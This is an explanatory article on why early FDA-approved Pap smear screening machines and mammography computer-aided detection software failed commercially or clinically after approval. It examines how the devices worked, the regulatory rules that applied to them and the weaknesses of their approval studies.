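# Why early diagnostic AI systems failed after regulatory approval

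## What Pap smears, mammograms and device approval involve

Computers began to help read cancer screening tests in ordinary American practice in the second half of the 1990s, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell, approved machines for two very common tests. Papnet, from Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, used neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to pick out suspicious cells on Pap smears, the slides of cervical cells that laboratories check for cancer and precancerous changes. The ImageChecker M1000, from R2 Technology, marked suspicious places on mammograms, the X-ray images that radiologists check for breast cancer. Software like the ImageChecker's is usually called computer-aided detection, or CAD.

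FDA approved Papnet in November 1995, and by March 1999 its maker was bankrupt. Investors had once valued the company at $400 million, according to *Demise of a Wall Street Star*, a trade-press account in In Vivo. FDA first approved mammography CAD in June 1998, and 92.3% of US digital mammography facilities used it by 2016, Radiology Business reported. Yet Kaiser Permanente Washington's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reported that CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy across more than 625,000 mammograms read with and without it.

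A device can fail commercially, because too few people buy it, or clinically, because it leaves patients no better off. Papnet failed commercially, but its maker's bankruptcy is not evidence of whether the device could find disease. Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography sold very well but failed clinically. Some knowledge of the screening work these devices were added to helps explain why approval guaranteed neither sales nor benefit to patients.

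### Reading a Pap smear

In a Pap smear, a clinician scrapes cells from the cervix and spreads them on a glass slide, which a laboratory stains to make the cells visible. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, examines the whole slide under a microscope, one field of view at a time. Anything suspicious goes to a pathologist, the physician who makes the diagnosis. A woman with a worrying result may have a biopsy, which shows whether she has CIN2+ (cervical intraepithelial neoplasia of grade 2 or worse), the precancer that cervical screening aims to find.

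The hard part of reading a Pap smear is spotting the few abnormal cells. *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, a 1990 Los Angeles Times article, quotes Papnet's co-inventor Mark Rutenberg describing the job as finding "as few as 10 bad cells out of 300,000." Rutenberg was selling a machine for the task, but *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also lists a scarcity of abnormal cells among the causes of misses, along with blood, debris and inattention. Abnormal slides are rare too, at two or three in a hundred according to the newspaper. The usual load at one North Hollywood laboratory was 80 to 100 slides a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* (1988), so a cytotechnologist there would have seen perhaps two or three abnormal slides a day.

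CDC separates sampling errors, in which the abnormal cells never reach the slide, from laboratory errors, in which the cells are on the slide but the reader misses them. A machine that reads slides cannot correct a sampling error. To estimate laboratory errors, staff reread slides that they have already reported as negative. In CDC's example, a laboratory finds 20 positive slides among 1,000, then rereads the other 980 and finds 5 more. Its false-negative rate is 5/(5+20), or 20%. CDC thought a laboratory with a rate above 20% might have a problem. The lowest rate that manual reading could achieve was about 5%.

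Most misses do no lasting harm, because cervical cancer develops slowly and women return for screening. If a laboratory misses a quarter of abnormal slides and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same woman three years running is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. The real chance is probably higher, since a lesion that sheds few cells one year may well shed few the next, but repeat screening still limits the benefit of reading each slide more accurately. The benefit is also limited because, according to the CDC report, most of the American women who would die of cervical cancer in 1997 had not had a Pap smear in the past five years, or had never had one.

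### Why laboratories wanted machines

The individual misses were still terrible, and they reached the newspapers and the courts. The Los Angeles Times reported the case of Robin Sealander, a 26-year-old Californian who had three negative Pap smears despite heavy bleeding. Four months after the last smear, another doctor found a cancer visible to the naked eye, and she died fifteen months later. Her father sued the laboratory and her gynaecologist, and the parties settled. A pathologist who examined the last slide testified that it might have been an unsatisfactory specimen. If so, a more careful search of the slide might not have saved her.

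California had shut the country's largest Pap smear laboratory the year before that article, after a survey team put its error rate at 21%. Congress had already passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, or CLIA. *The influence of CLIA 88* (1998) traces the law in part to a *Wall Street Journal* article about misread smears, which prompted committee hearings. According to *Smear Campaign*, a June 1996 trade report in In Vivo, CLIA rules limit a cytotechnologist to 100 slides a day and require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the smears they have called negative.

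Rechecking a random tenth of slides is the right way to estimate a laboratory's error rate, but it finds few of the women whose disease the laboratory has missed. In CDC's example, rechecking 98 of 980 slides would find, on average, 0.5 of the five missed cases. US laboratories read more than 50 million smears a year, so the rule also requires close to five million extra readings. Cytotechnologists were already scarce, and in Los Angeles their salaries had risen from about $20,000 to as much as $50,000 in two years. A machine that could direct the recheck to the right slides or cells was therefore appealing.

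### Reading a mammogram

A screening mammogram usually consists of two X-ray views of each breast, taken of a woman with no symptoms. The radiologist looks for masses, distorted tissue and tiny specks of calcium, compares the images with the woman's earlier ones, and decides whether to call her back for more tests. A mammogram flattens the breast into a single plane, so abnormal findings overlap with normal tissue, which is why *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* calls the reading a challenging visual task.

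*Breast Imaging*, an article from a multidisciplinary breast centre, reports that between 30% and 70% of the cancers diagnosed in screening programmes are visible on earlier mammograms that radiologists read as normal. Hindsight inflates that range, since a faint shadow is much easier to see once you know where the cancer is. The article attributes half of these misses to detection errors and half to reading errors. A machine that marks places on an image can point out a spot the radiologist never noticed, but it helps much less when the radiologist saw the spot and judged it harmless.

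Much of Europe has a second radiologist read each mammogram to catch cancers the first one misses. European guidelines call for two independent readings, according to Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. In *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 women in the Copenhagen area in 2012–2013, the first reader alone caught 379 cancers, with 1,560 false alarms. After both readers had reached a consensus, the programme caught 416 cancers, with 1,288 false alarms. Double reading is rare in the United States, and software that could stand in for the second radiologist would have been useful.

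### Measuring how well a reader does

Take 1,000 women who come for a screening mammogram, about 5 of whom have breast cancer. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams* give the average performance of US radiologists from 2007 to 2013. Rounded to whole women, those averages produce this result:

| | Cancer found within a year | No cancer | Total |
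|---|---|---|---|
| Called back | 4 | 110 | 114 |
| Told the mammogram is normal | 1 | 885 | 886 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 4 of 5, or 80%. (The consortium's actual figure is 86.9%, but five women are too few to show it exactly.) Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 885 of 995, or 89%. The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the radiologist calls back, here 114 of 1,000, or 11.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of people with positive results who have the disease, here only 4 of 114, or 3.5%.

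Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the same radiologist, with the same sensitivity and specificity, read 1,000 mammograms of which 500 showed cancer, about 400 of some 455 positive results would be correct, and the value would rise to 88%.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Some were missed at the screen, like the single cancer in the second row of the table, and others have grown since. The count depends on how long the interval is. The US consortium follows women for one year and finds about 0.7 missed cancers per 1,000 examinations. The Danish programme, which invites women every two years, had 3.0 interval cancers per 1,000 women and a sensitivity of 72.0%. Part of the difference comes from the longer interval, and part probably from the Danish programme recalling fewer women, 31 per 1,000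 against 114 in the table.

The table also shows that even a perfect detection machine could find only one more cancer per 1,000 women. If it lowers the radiologist's specificity by one percentage point, ten more healthy women per 1,000 are called back. Because cancers are so rare, a study in ordinary screening needs some 40,000 women to collect 200 of them, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to test on sets of images with a much higher share of cancers than clinics see.

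### What FDA asks

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) explains that any device not on sale before 28 May 1976 automatically starts in class III, the strictest. A class III device needs premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective. The lighter route, 510(k) clearance, requires the new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market that does not need premarket approval. FDA "approves" a device through PMA and "clears" it through 510(k); "authorisation" covers both. Papnet and the ImageChecker both went through premarket approval, so the lighter route cannot explain their later troubles.

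FDA approved both Papnet and the ImageChecker as adjuncts, meaning additions to the normal reading. FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) limits Papnet to smears that a laboratory has already reported as negative and makes it an adjunct to "all standard laboratory quality control and mandated re-screening procedures." A laboratory that bought Papnet therefore still had to do its 10% recheck. NeoPath's rival device, AutoPap, had permission to replace the random selection of slides for that recheck. The ImageChecker's entry in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database specifies that the marks appear only after the radiologist has finished an initial reading.

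An adjunct saves no labour if people use it as the label directs. Edward Kaufman, medical director of one of the big laboratory chains, told In Vivo in 1996 that the new Pap smear technologies were supplements to existing work, "so there is an added cost." An adjunct helps a patient only if a human reader looks again and changes a decision for the better.

In 2020, the FDA issued an order moving mammography CAD from class III to class II, which opened the 510(k) route to it. The order requires manufacturers to show that the device improves reader performance in its intended population, on measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive value. It does not require evidence on what the device costs, whether anyone will pay for it or use it as the label directs, or whether fewer women die. Accuracy serves as a proxy for patient benefit because it is quicker or cheaper to measure. This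 is defensible, since a trial that counted breast cancer deaths would need a great many women and years of follow-up, and the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software before the trial finished.

How little FDA asked for afterwards is harder to defend. One commenter on the draft order wanted FDA to be able to require data from clinical use. The agency refused, although it kept a general power to order such studies. It wrote that it had required none in nearly 20 years of regulating these devices, had seen no signal that any were necessary, and had received no medical device reports about the devices in ten years. But such reports catch malfunctions and injuries that somebody traces to a device. Nobody is likely to file one when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark, or passes over a cancer that the software left unmarked.

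The main dates run from the first approvals to that order:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | FDA approves AutoPap to select negative smears for rechecking | In Vivo |
| 8 November 1995 | FDA approves Papnet, nearly 14 months after the application | FDA |
| May 1996 | FDA approves ThinPrep, a cleaner way of preparing the slide | In Vivo |
| 26 June 1998 | FDA approves the ImageChecker M1000, about six months after the application | FDA |
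| 26 March 1999 | Papnet's maker announces that it has entered bankruptcy proceedings | NetMed's *Form 10-K* (1999), the annual report of a Papnet licensee |
| 2008 | 91.4% of US digital mammography facilities use CAD | Radiology Business |
| 4 June 2009 | Papnet's approval ends, by then in the hands of BD Diagnostics | FDA |
| September 2015 | The study of more than 625,000 mammograms finds no gain in accuracy from CAD | Kaiser Permanente Washington |
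| 2016 | 92.3% of US digital mammography facilities use CAD | Radiology Business |
| 21 February 2020 | Mammography CAD moves to class II | FDA |

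## How the approved machines worked

Each of these machines searched an image and picked out a small part of it for a person to examine. With Papnet and the mammography software, a person had already read the whole slide or film. Later Pap smear machines let laboratories skip whatever the machine did not select, which saved labour but meant that a person might never see an abnormal cell.

### Papnet

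Papnet rechecked smears that a laboratory had already read in the usual way and reported as negative. According to In Vivo, the physician, the patient or whoever was paying had to request the extra test. The laboratory then shipped the slide to a Neuromedical Systems centre, where a scanner and neural networks searched it for the 128 cells most likely to be abnormal. The centre recorded images of those cells on a digital tape and sent the tape and the slide back. A cytotechnologist looked through the images on a review station and, if any looked abnormal, examined the slide under the microscope again.

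The machine produced 128 images for every slide, showing the least normal-looking cells even when the woman was healthy, so its output did not indicate whether the smear was abnormal. On Rutenberg's figure of 300,000 cells per slide, this cut the search by a factor of more than 2,000, which greatly helped technologists find abnormal cells but did not help them judge those cells. If the networks left out the abnormal cells, the technologist saw 128 images of harmless cells and the negative report stood. If the networks included them, the technologist could still decide that they were harmless.

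This division of work suited the technology of the time. In Vivo explained that computers could measure single cells but struggled with the dense, overlapping clusters on an ordinary smear and had trouble telling whether a cell was normal. Papnet left that judgement to a person. It was still a difficult judgement, because FDA's approval covered findings from cancer down to "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance", a category for cells that look odd but do not amount to a diagnosis. The 128 oddest cells on a normal slide may well include a few of these.

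CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides* noted that, as of December 1997, FDA had not approved Papnet or its rival AutoPap for the first reading of a smear. It warned that a laboratory with such a machine was not necessarily less likely to have a serious problem, because its own staff still interpreted the slides.

### AutoPap and the slides nobody reads

NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC scanned smears in the laboratory that cytotechnologists had already called normal and selected those most likely to contain something abnormal. People reread these instead of a random 10%. FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) restricted the machine to conventional smears that a cytologist had found both normal and fit to interpret. Laboratories still had to recheck high-risk slides separately. Because CLIA required the 10% recheck, the Health Care Financing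 Administration, which ran CLIA, also had to accept the use of slides selected by the machine, and it did so in March 1996.

In CDC's example of 980 negative slides that include five misses, a random recheck of 98 slides would find an average of 0.5 misses. AutoPap scanned all 980, and a perfect ranking would have put all five misses among the 98 that staff reread. NeoPath claimed up to a fivefold improvement on random selection, which would mean finding at most two or three of the five. Staff reread 98 slides with or without the machine, so the laboratory got a better recheck for the same amount of human reading, plus the work of running the machine.

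NeoPath wanted to automate the whole job but settled for quality control, at least initially, because FDA's policies kept changing, according to *In Vivo*. FDA approved the quality-control version about seven months after the application, but took 23 months to approve AutoPap as a first reader. In September 1996, an FDA advisory panel recommended against first-reader use and asked for more studies comparing the machine with ordinary reading on new slides, The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported. The panel had good reason to ask for more, because a slide that AutoPap misranks as a first reader may go into storage unseen, whereas in quality control a person has already read it once.

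FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. According to the approval statement, which beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* reproduces, the machine sets aside up to 25% of the slides it processes as needing no further review and selects at least 15% for a second manual reading. For every 1,000 slides, people therefore do at least 750 first readings and 150 second readings, or 900 in total. Reading all 1,000 by hand and rechecking a tenth of the negatives takes nearly 1,100 readings, so the machine reduces the number of readings by at most about 18%.

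The machine was later renamed FocalPoint. *How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006) described two laboratories, at Kaiser in California and Massachusetts General Hospital, where no person read about a fifth of the slides put through the machine. David Wilbur, director of the Massachusetts laboratory, thought this improved specificity as well as productivity, because a slide that no person reads can't lead to a human false alarm. Of the machines described here, only FocalPoint and its successor could remove whole slides from the human workload.

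FDA did not allow laboratories to use the first-reader version on slides they had designated as high risk, which reduced the saving. One laboratory told Titus that it often learned a woman's risk status only after her slide was in the machine. Staff then had to take the slide out, and the share of slides that went unread fell from 23 or 24% to about 18%. Some users thought the exclusion perverse because it sent the slides of the women at highest risk to what they considered the weaker method. According to one of them, FDA argued that a batch with many high-risk slides would push other abnormal slides down the ranking. The same user replied that this could not cause an abnormal slide to be stored unread, because the cut-off is a fixed score that does not depend on the other slides in the batch. The selection of slides for a second reading does depend on rank, however, so FDA's concern still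 applies there.

### Machines that steer the microscope

Cytyc's ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in June 2003, shortens the review of each slide but does not reduce the number of slides to review. It accepts only ThinPrep slides, which carry a thin, cleaned layer of cells. The laboratory must treat them with Cytyc's own stain, which shows how much DNA a nucleus contains. An image processor scans the slide, measures cell features such as the darkness of the nuclei, and stores the coordinates of 22 fields of view.

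The slide then goes to a microscope with a motorised stage. The cytotechnologist presses a key and the stage moves to each of the 22 fields in turn. If they all look normal, the technologist can report the slide as negative. If any looks abnormal, the technologist must go through the whole slide, about 120 fields, according to Cytyc's label.

The choice of 22 came from a small experiment, which Innolitics' *ThinPrep (R) Imaging System* reproduces from FDA's summary. Two cytotechnologists read 208 slides by hand, and then again through the machine with 20, 15 and 25 fields:

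| Abnormal slides missed | By hand | 15 fields | 20 fields | 25 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologist A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Cytotechnologist B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Cytyc chose 20 fields and added two more to show clusters of cells. Technologists missed more abnormal slides with 25 fields than with 20, but they should be able to find anything in 25 fields that they could find in 20, so the extra misses look like ordinary reader inconsistency. The set had only about 18 abnormal slides, too few to separate that inconsistency from any real effect of the number of fields.

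The number of fields the processor selects matters because, on a slide that looks normal, nobody has to look at the other hundred or so. The FDA's summary identifies the system's main indirect risk as the processor leaving out the most significant fields, which may lead the technologist to report a diseased slide as negative. Papnet showed a technologist an even smaller part of the slide, but only after someone had examined all of it.

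In return, the laboratory becomes more productive. The ThinPrep Imaging System's label allowed 200 slides a day, twice the CLIA limit for reading by hand. In 2010 FDA told laboratories how to count slides towards the limit. CAP Today's *FDA guidance* (2010) explains that a slide counts as half if the technologist looks only at the selected fields, as one for a full manual reading, and as one and a half for both, and that the day's total may not exceed 100. If a fraction *f* of slides needs both, the average slide counts as 0.5 + *f*, and the daily maximum is 100/(0.5 + *f*). The maximum is about 167 slides if one in ten needs a full reading, but only 100, the same as for reading by hand, if half of them do. FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* also warned that the limit on a label is a maximum, which laboratories should never use as a performance target.

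BD Diagnostics won approval for FocalPoint GS in 2008. It combines ranking with guided reading (Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani, *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, 2011). The machine ranks the slides, then takes the technologist to the 10 fields on each slide most likely to hold something abnormal. A suspicious field triggers a full reading. It also selects for another check the highest-ranked 15% of slides that people have called negative. According to BD, laboratories can leave up to 25% of slides unread. The original label allowed 170 slides a day, as Gagnon (2012) told a federal advisory committee on laboratories.

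With the newest of these systems, Hologic's Genius, readers don't need a microscope for most slides. Under its label, the reader reviews digital images of the cells and returns to the glass slide only when the diagnosis is uncertain (Hologic, 2024). Papnet's technologists also moved from selected images to the glass, but they were checking slides that someone had already read.

### Marking a mammogram

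The mammography software searched for two kinds of abnormality, specks of calcium and masses. The fullest account of how it did so concerns Second Look, a rival to the ImageChecker from CADx Medical Systems, which FDA approved in January 2002. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) describes a self-contained unit with a scanner, a computer, a touchscreen and a printer. An operator loads the woman's X-ray films and enters her details, and a laser scans each film to produce a digital image. The search for calcium then has four steps:

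1. A filter brightens small bright spots.
2. The program separates each spot from its background by comparing it with the brightness nearby, and keeps the spots whose shapes are typical of cancer.
3. It groups the remaining spots so that each lies within 3 mm of another in the same group, and discards any group of three or fewer.
4. It measures how the spots in each group vary in position and brightness, and keeps the groups that meet its requirements.

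The 3 mm rule applies to the distance between neighbouring specks, not to the length of the whole cluster. Five specks in a row, 2.5 mm apart, form a cluster 10 mm long. Three specks are too few to form a cluster, however suspicious each one looks, so a cancer that shows only as three specks gets no calcium mark.

To find masses, the program uses a coarser version of the image, in which each pixel is 0.7 mm wide. A mass 10 mm across is about 14 pixels wide at this scale, while most specks of calcium are smaller than a single pixel. A second filter emphasises roughly round regions that are brighter than their surroundings, and the program compares their size and shape with reference values. Radiologists also look for distorted tissue, which this kind of filter probably detects less reliably because the tissue may have neither a bright centre nor a round outline.

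The program treats each image separately until the last stage. It then gives every candidate a score proportional to its estimated likelihood of being cancer, and classifiers compare the candidates from all the films in the case and select the set most likely to contain a cancer. Whether a spot is marked therefore depends partly on the other candidates in the case. FDA's description includes no comparison with the woman's earlier mammograms, although radiologists rely on that comparison.

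The program printed a sheet of paper with small pictures of the films. Rectangles marked suspected clusters of calcium specks and ellipses marked suspected masses, each drawn to roughly the size of the lesion. The sheet did not show the likelihood scores, so a radiologist could not tell a mark that had barely qualified from the program's strongest candidate. The FDA acknowledged in its summary that Second Look "will mark many non-malignant areas."

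The ImageChecker followed the same sequence but displayed its marks on video monitors instead of paper. A laser scanned the films, a computer searched the digital images, and markers highlighted suspicious places (FDA, 1998). In January 1999, FDA approved a new version that significantly reduced extraneous marks and was modestly better at detecting masses, according to beudamed's copy of the record. FDA's database lists 26 supplements to the original approval, which are applications to change the device or its label. Because the software changed, a study of the ImageChecker covers only one version of it.

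### Why the radiologist reads first

Both mammography devices came with a fixed order of use. The radiologist first reads the films in the ordinary way and decides whether the woman needs further tests, and only then looks at the software's marks and re-examines those places on the original films. If Second Look makes no marks, the radiologist has nothing to re-examine. According to FDA's summary, a decision about further tests must rest on the mammogram and the clinical information, never on the printout. A radiologist who has decided to recall a woman should therefore not cancel the recall because the software did not mark the suspicious area.

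Because the radiologist checks the marks after deciding whom to recall, this check can add women to the recall list but cannot remove any. The numbers of cancers found and false alarms can therefore rise or stay the same, so sensitivity cannot be lower than after the first reading, and specificity cannot be higher.

The FDA's summary states that Second Look does not increase the potential for missed cancers when radiologists follow the label. This follows from the label's instructions, as long as radiologists do the first reading as carefully as they would without the software. Those instructions also mean that the software can only add work. An operator has to scan the films and file the printouts, and the radiologist has to look again at every marked place. In the manufacturer's study, radiologists estimated that this added 20% or less to their reading time in 92% of cases. Any woman they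 then recall needs more tests.

FDA still limits such software to this role. The current regulation, which Innolitics' *M1000 ImageChecker* reproduces, prohibits the software from replacing a radiologist's review, sorting patients or recommending a diagnosis. FDA allowed AutoPap to sort slides in 1998, about seven weeks before it approved the ImageChecker as an aid with no sorting role.

| Machine and year of FDA approval | What the machine decides | What people still do | Is labour saved? |
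|---|---|---|---|
| Papnet, 1995 | Which 128 cells to show from a smear already reported as negative | Read the whole slide first, review the images, return to the microscope if any look wrong | No, it adds a review |
| AutoPap 300 QC, 1995 | Which negative smears to recheck | Read every slide, then reread the selected ones | No, the rereading is better aimed but no shorter |
| AutoPap as first reader (later FocalPoint), 1998 | Which slides, up to 25%, need no reading, and which need two | Read the rest, reread at least 15%, read high-risk slides separately | Yes, about 18% of readings at best |
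| ThinPrep Imaging System, 2003 | Which 22 fields to show | Review those fields, and the whole slide if any look abnormal | Yes, unless about half the slides need a full reading |
| FocalPoint GS, 2008 | Which slides need no reading, which 10 fields to show, which negatives to recheck | Review the fields, read suspicious slides in full, recheck the selected negatives | Yes, with up to 170 slides a day on the original label |
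| ImageChecker, 1998, and Second Look, 2002 | Which places on a mammogram to mark | Read the films first, then look again at each mark | No, it adds a second look |

The order of use also limits how well the software can substitute for a second radiologist. According to FDA's summary for Second Look, double reading raises sensitivity by 5–15%. A second radiologist can also persuade the first that a shadow is harmless, and in the Copenhagen programme, consensus between two readers reduced false alarms as well as finding more cancers. Software used as labelled can help radiologists catch cancers they missed, but it cannot reduce false alarms.

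## What the approval studies measured

The studies that manufacturers submitted for approval mostly measured how often the system detected disease. The manufacturers then estimated how readers would respond, but they did not test whether patients fared better. For a detection to help a patient, a reader has to agree that the area looks suspicious, further tests have to confirm the disease, and treatment has to do more good than it would have done later.

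### How Second Look's marks became a claim about missed cancers

FDA published the estimate for Second Look in enough detail to follow from start to finish. In a study called ROSE-1, 17 institutions collected 402 screening mammograms that radiologists had read as normal or benign. Within 24 months, each of these women had another screening mammogram that led to a diagnosis of breast cancer. Both sets of films were available for 377 women. The calculation that FDA described has five steps:

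1. Three radiologists, who did not know what had happened to the women, independently read the 377 earlier mammograms. In 313 cases at least one of them recommended a work-up, meaning further tests or an early repeat.
2. Two other radiologists, who had the later films, checked the 313 cases. In 177, the panel had pointed to the place where the cancer later appeared.
3. The software marked the cancer in 62.7% of the 177, or 111 cases.
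4. The manufacturer weighted each of the 111 by the share of the three panel radiologists who had picked out the cancer unaided. A cancer that all three had picked counted as 1, and one that a single radiologist had picked counted as 1/3. The weights added up to 80.3, the number of women for whom a prompted radiologist would supposedly have ordered a work-up.
5. The manufacturer divided 80.3 by 306, its count of the misses that were visible in hindsight. These were 242 cases in which the two checking radiologists could see something at the site of the cancer, plus the 64 that no panel radiologist had wanted to work up, all of which the manufacturer assumed to be visible.

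The result was 80.3/306, or 26.2% (95% confidence interval 21.9% to 30.7%). FDA accepted it as a "clinically significant" reduction of at least that size in missed cancers. But the 26.2% is a prediction of what radiologists would have done with the software's marks, because no radiologist in ROSE-1 saw them when making a decision.

### What the calculation assumes

The prediction depends mainly on the assumption that a radiologist in ordinary practice, prompted by a mark, would act as often as the panel did without one. The panel cast 241 of a possible 333 votes for the 111 marked cancers, which gives the total of 80.3 and an average weight of 72%. The reduction would be 13% if prompted radiologists acted half as often as the panel, and 36% if they acted on every correct mark.

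The FDA considered 72% a cautious figure. A panel radiologist who missed a cancer had either overlooked it or seen it and judged it harmless. Nobody recorded which, so the manufacturer treated every miss as a misjudgement that a mark would not have changed. Some of the radiologists had presumably overlooked the cancer, so a mark might have led more of them to identify it.

That argument is sound, but it leaves out how a panel differs from a clinic. The panel's three members read 377 films each, 1,131 readings in all, and recommended a work-up in at least 313 of them, or 28%. Radiologists using Second Look in ordinary screening did so for about 17% of women. Some of that gap is expected, because every woman in the panel's set went on to have cancer. But in 136 of the 313 readings, the panel member had pointed only to places where the cancer did not later appear. The panel's members were inclined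 to call for more tests, and they had no patients to alarm by doing so. A clinician also sees each correct mark among several false ones, and later studies found that clinicians dismissed many of the correct ones.

"False negative" also has an unusual meaning in ROSE-1. In the earlier table of 1,000 women, the missed cancer came to light within a year of a normal result. Every cancer in ROSE-1 was found by a later screening mammogram. The study left out interval cancers, which women or their doctors discovered between screens, although these include the fast-growing tumours for which a miss probably matters most. Second Look offered the women in ROSE-1 a diagnosis up to two years sooner.

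Even if a radiologist agrees to investigate a faint shadow, it may look harmless on the extra views, and the woman may go home with the same normal result as before. The calculation still counts her cancer as found. The confidence interval does not account for these uncertainties, because it reflects only chance variation in which cases the institutions collected.

### The same method in a rival product

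FDA was franker about a very similar calculation for MammoReader, a product of Intelligent Systems Software that it approved on 15 January 2002, two weeks before Second Look. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, despite its title, reproduces FDA's summary for MammoReader. Three radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 327 women with cancer and judged whether they would have recalled the woman if something had drawn their attention to the lesion. The weighting worked like this:

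| Radiologists who would have recalled the woman | Earlier mammograms | Software marked the lesion | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 39 |
| 2 of 3 | 56 | 41 | 2/3 | 27.3 |
| 1 of 3 | 56 | 26 | 1/3 | 8.7 |
| Total | 165 | 106 | | 75 |

The manufacturer presented 23% (75 divided by 327) as the share of women whose cancer radiologists could have found earlier, by 14 months on average. FDA warned that the percentage "may be overestimated" because the radiologists had the later films and reports and so knew where the cancer was. Second Look's study was better in that respect because its panel did not know. But MammoReader's radiologists did answer the relevant question of what they would do if something pointed to the lesion.

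The software marked 74% of the lesions that all three radiologists found worth investigating, but 46% of those that only one did. It was therefore better at catching obvious lesions that a radiologist had overlooked than at finding subtle cancers. That fits the purpose on the label, but it also means that a careful radiologist would probably have seen many of the lesions it marked correctly.

### Work-ups in ordinary screening

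The manufacturer of Second Look also ran ROSE-2, a sequential reading study in real screening. Ten experienced mammographers at five institutions read 3,946 consecutive mammograms, recorded a decision for each, then looked at the software's printout and recorded a second decision. The number of women recommended for work-up rose from 657 to 677.

The FDA called the increase in the work-up rate, from 16.6% to 17.2%, statistically insignificant because the two confidence intervals overlapped. That test suits two separate groups of women, but here the same radiologists judged the same women twice. Twenty decisions changed towards a work-up, and the label's rules allowed none to change the other way, so the marks certainly added work-ups. Whether five more per 1,000 women is a lot is a matter of judgement, and depends on how many of the 20 had cancer.

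FDA's summary doesn't give the number of cancers among them, and the number would have settled little. If radiologists find about 4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, as in the earlier table, the ten would have found about 16. If the software raised detection by a tenth, the gain FDA credited to the ImageChecker, they would have found one or two more on average, and none about one time in five. ROSE-2 could measure extra work-ups but was far too small to measure a gain in cancers found.

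The study's data also give reason to question its baseline. In the months before it began, the same radiologists had recommended work-ups for 516 of 3,876 women, or 13.3%. During the study, their rate was 16.6% before they saw the software's marks. At the old rate, they would have recommended work-ups for about 525 of the study's 3,946 women. They therefore recommended about 130 extra work-ups that were not attributed to the software, more than six times the 20 that it added.

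FDA took the jump as a sign of how much radiologists' rates vary naturally, which made the 20 look trivial. But the two confidence intervals, 12.3–14.4% and 15.5–17.8%, do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the jump. The women may have differed between the two periods. The radiologists may also have read differently because they were in a study or knew that a machine would check their readings. If so, the first reading in ROSE-2 was not an ordinary unaided reading, and the software's real effect could be larger or smaller than the study measured.

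FDA had heard about this problem years earlier. At a public workshop summarised in FDA (1996), David Zahniser of Cytyc argued that taking part in any trial makes people more attentive, so a trial needs two groups, one with the machine and one without, both equally aware of being studied. Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories worried that in routine use, readers would instead grow complacent with a machine as backup. A sequential study cannot detect either effect, because it compares each reader with the same reader a few minutes earlier.

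MammoReader's manufacturer used a design closer to Zahniser's. Ten radiologists read the same 300 screening mammograms, each with marks available for a random half. They learned whether marks were available for a case only after finishing their ordinary reading. They recalled 18.1% of cases when marks were available and 15.1% when they were not, a difference of 45 recalls in 1,500 readings. In their optional notes, they attributed only nine recalls to the software. That is 0.6% of readings, close to the 0.5% in ROSE-2 but only a fifth of the difference in the randomised comparison. The notes may have been incomplete and the sample was small, but the gap is a reason to doubt that radiologists can report how much a machine has influenced them.

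### The ImageChecker's shrinking claim

When the ImageChecker reached the market in June 1998, FDA announced that the device had improved radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It explained that radiologists overlook about half of the 20 missed cancers and that the other half look benign. The announcement did not include the calculation, but the result is about 88 if the software marks 77% of the ten overlooked cancers and the radiologist acts on every one of those marks.

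The figure of 77% comes from the published version of the manufacturer's research. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) covered 1,083 cancers from 13 facilities, with earlier mammograms for 427 of them. In hindsight, something was visible on 286 of the earlier mammograms. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcomes judged that 115 of these had warranted recall, and the software marked 89 of the 115, or 77%. The paper concluded that the software could cut the false-negative rate by 77% without raising the recall rate.

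The first half of that conclusion holds only if every prompted radiologist acts on the prompt. The second half relies on the recall rates of 14 radiologists, which were 8.3% before their facilities installed the software and 7.6% afterwards. Software used as labelled can only add recalls, so something else must have lowered the rate, such as a different mix of women or a change in how the radiologists did their first reading. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the software's effect.

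Burhenne's figures also show how much depends on what one divides by. The three mammography studies agree closely when the denominator is the same:

| Software | Misses credited to it | Share of misses the panel would have recalled | Share of misses visible in hindsight | Share of all earlier mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker | 89 | 77% of 115 | 31% of 286 | 21% of 427 |
| MammoReader | 75 | 69% of 109 | No figure | 23% of 327 |
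| Second Look | 80.3 | No comparable figure | 26% of 306 | 21% of 377 |

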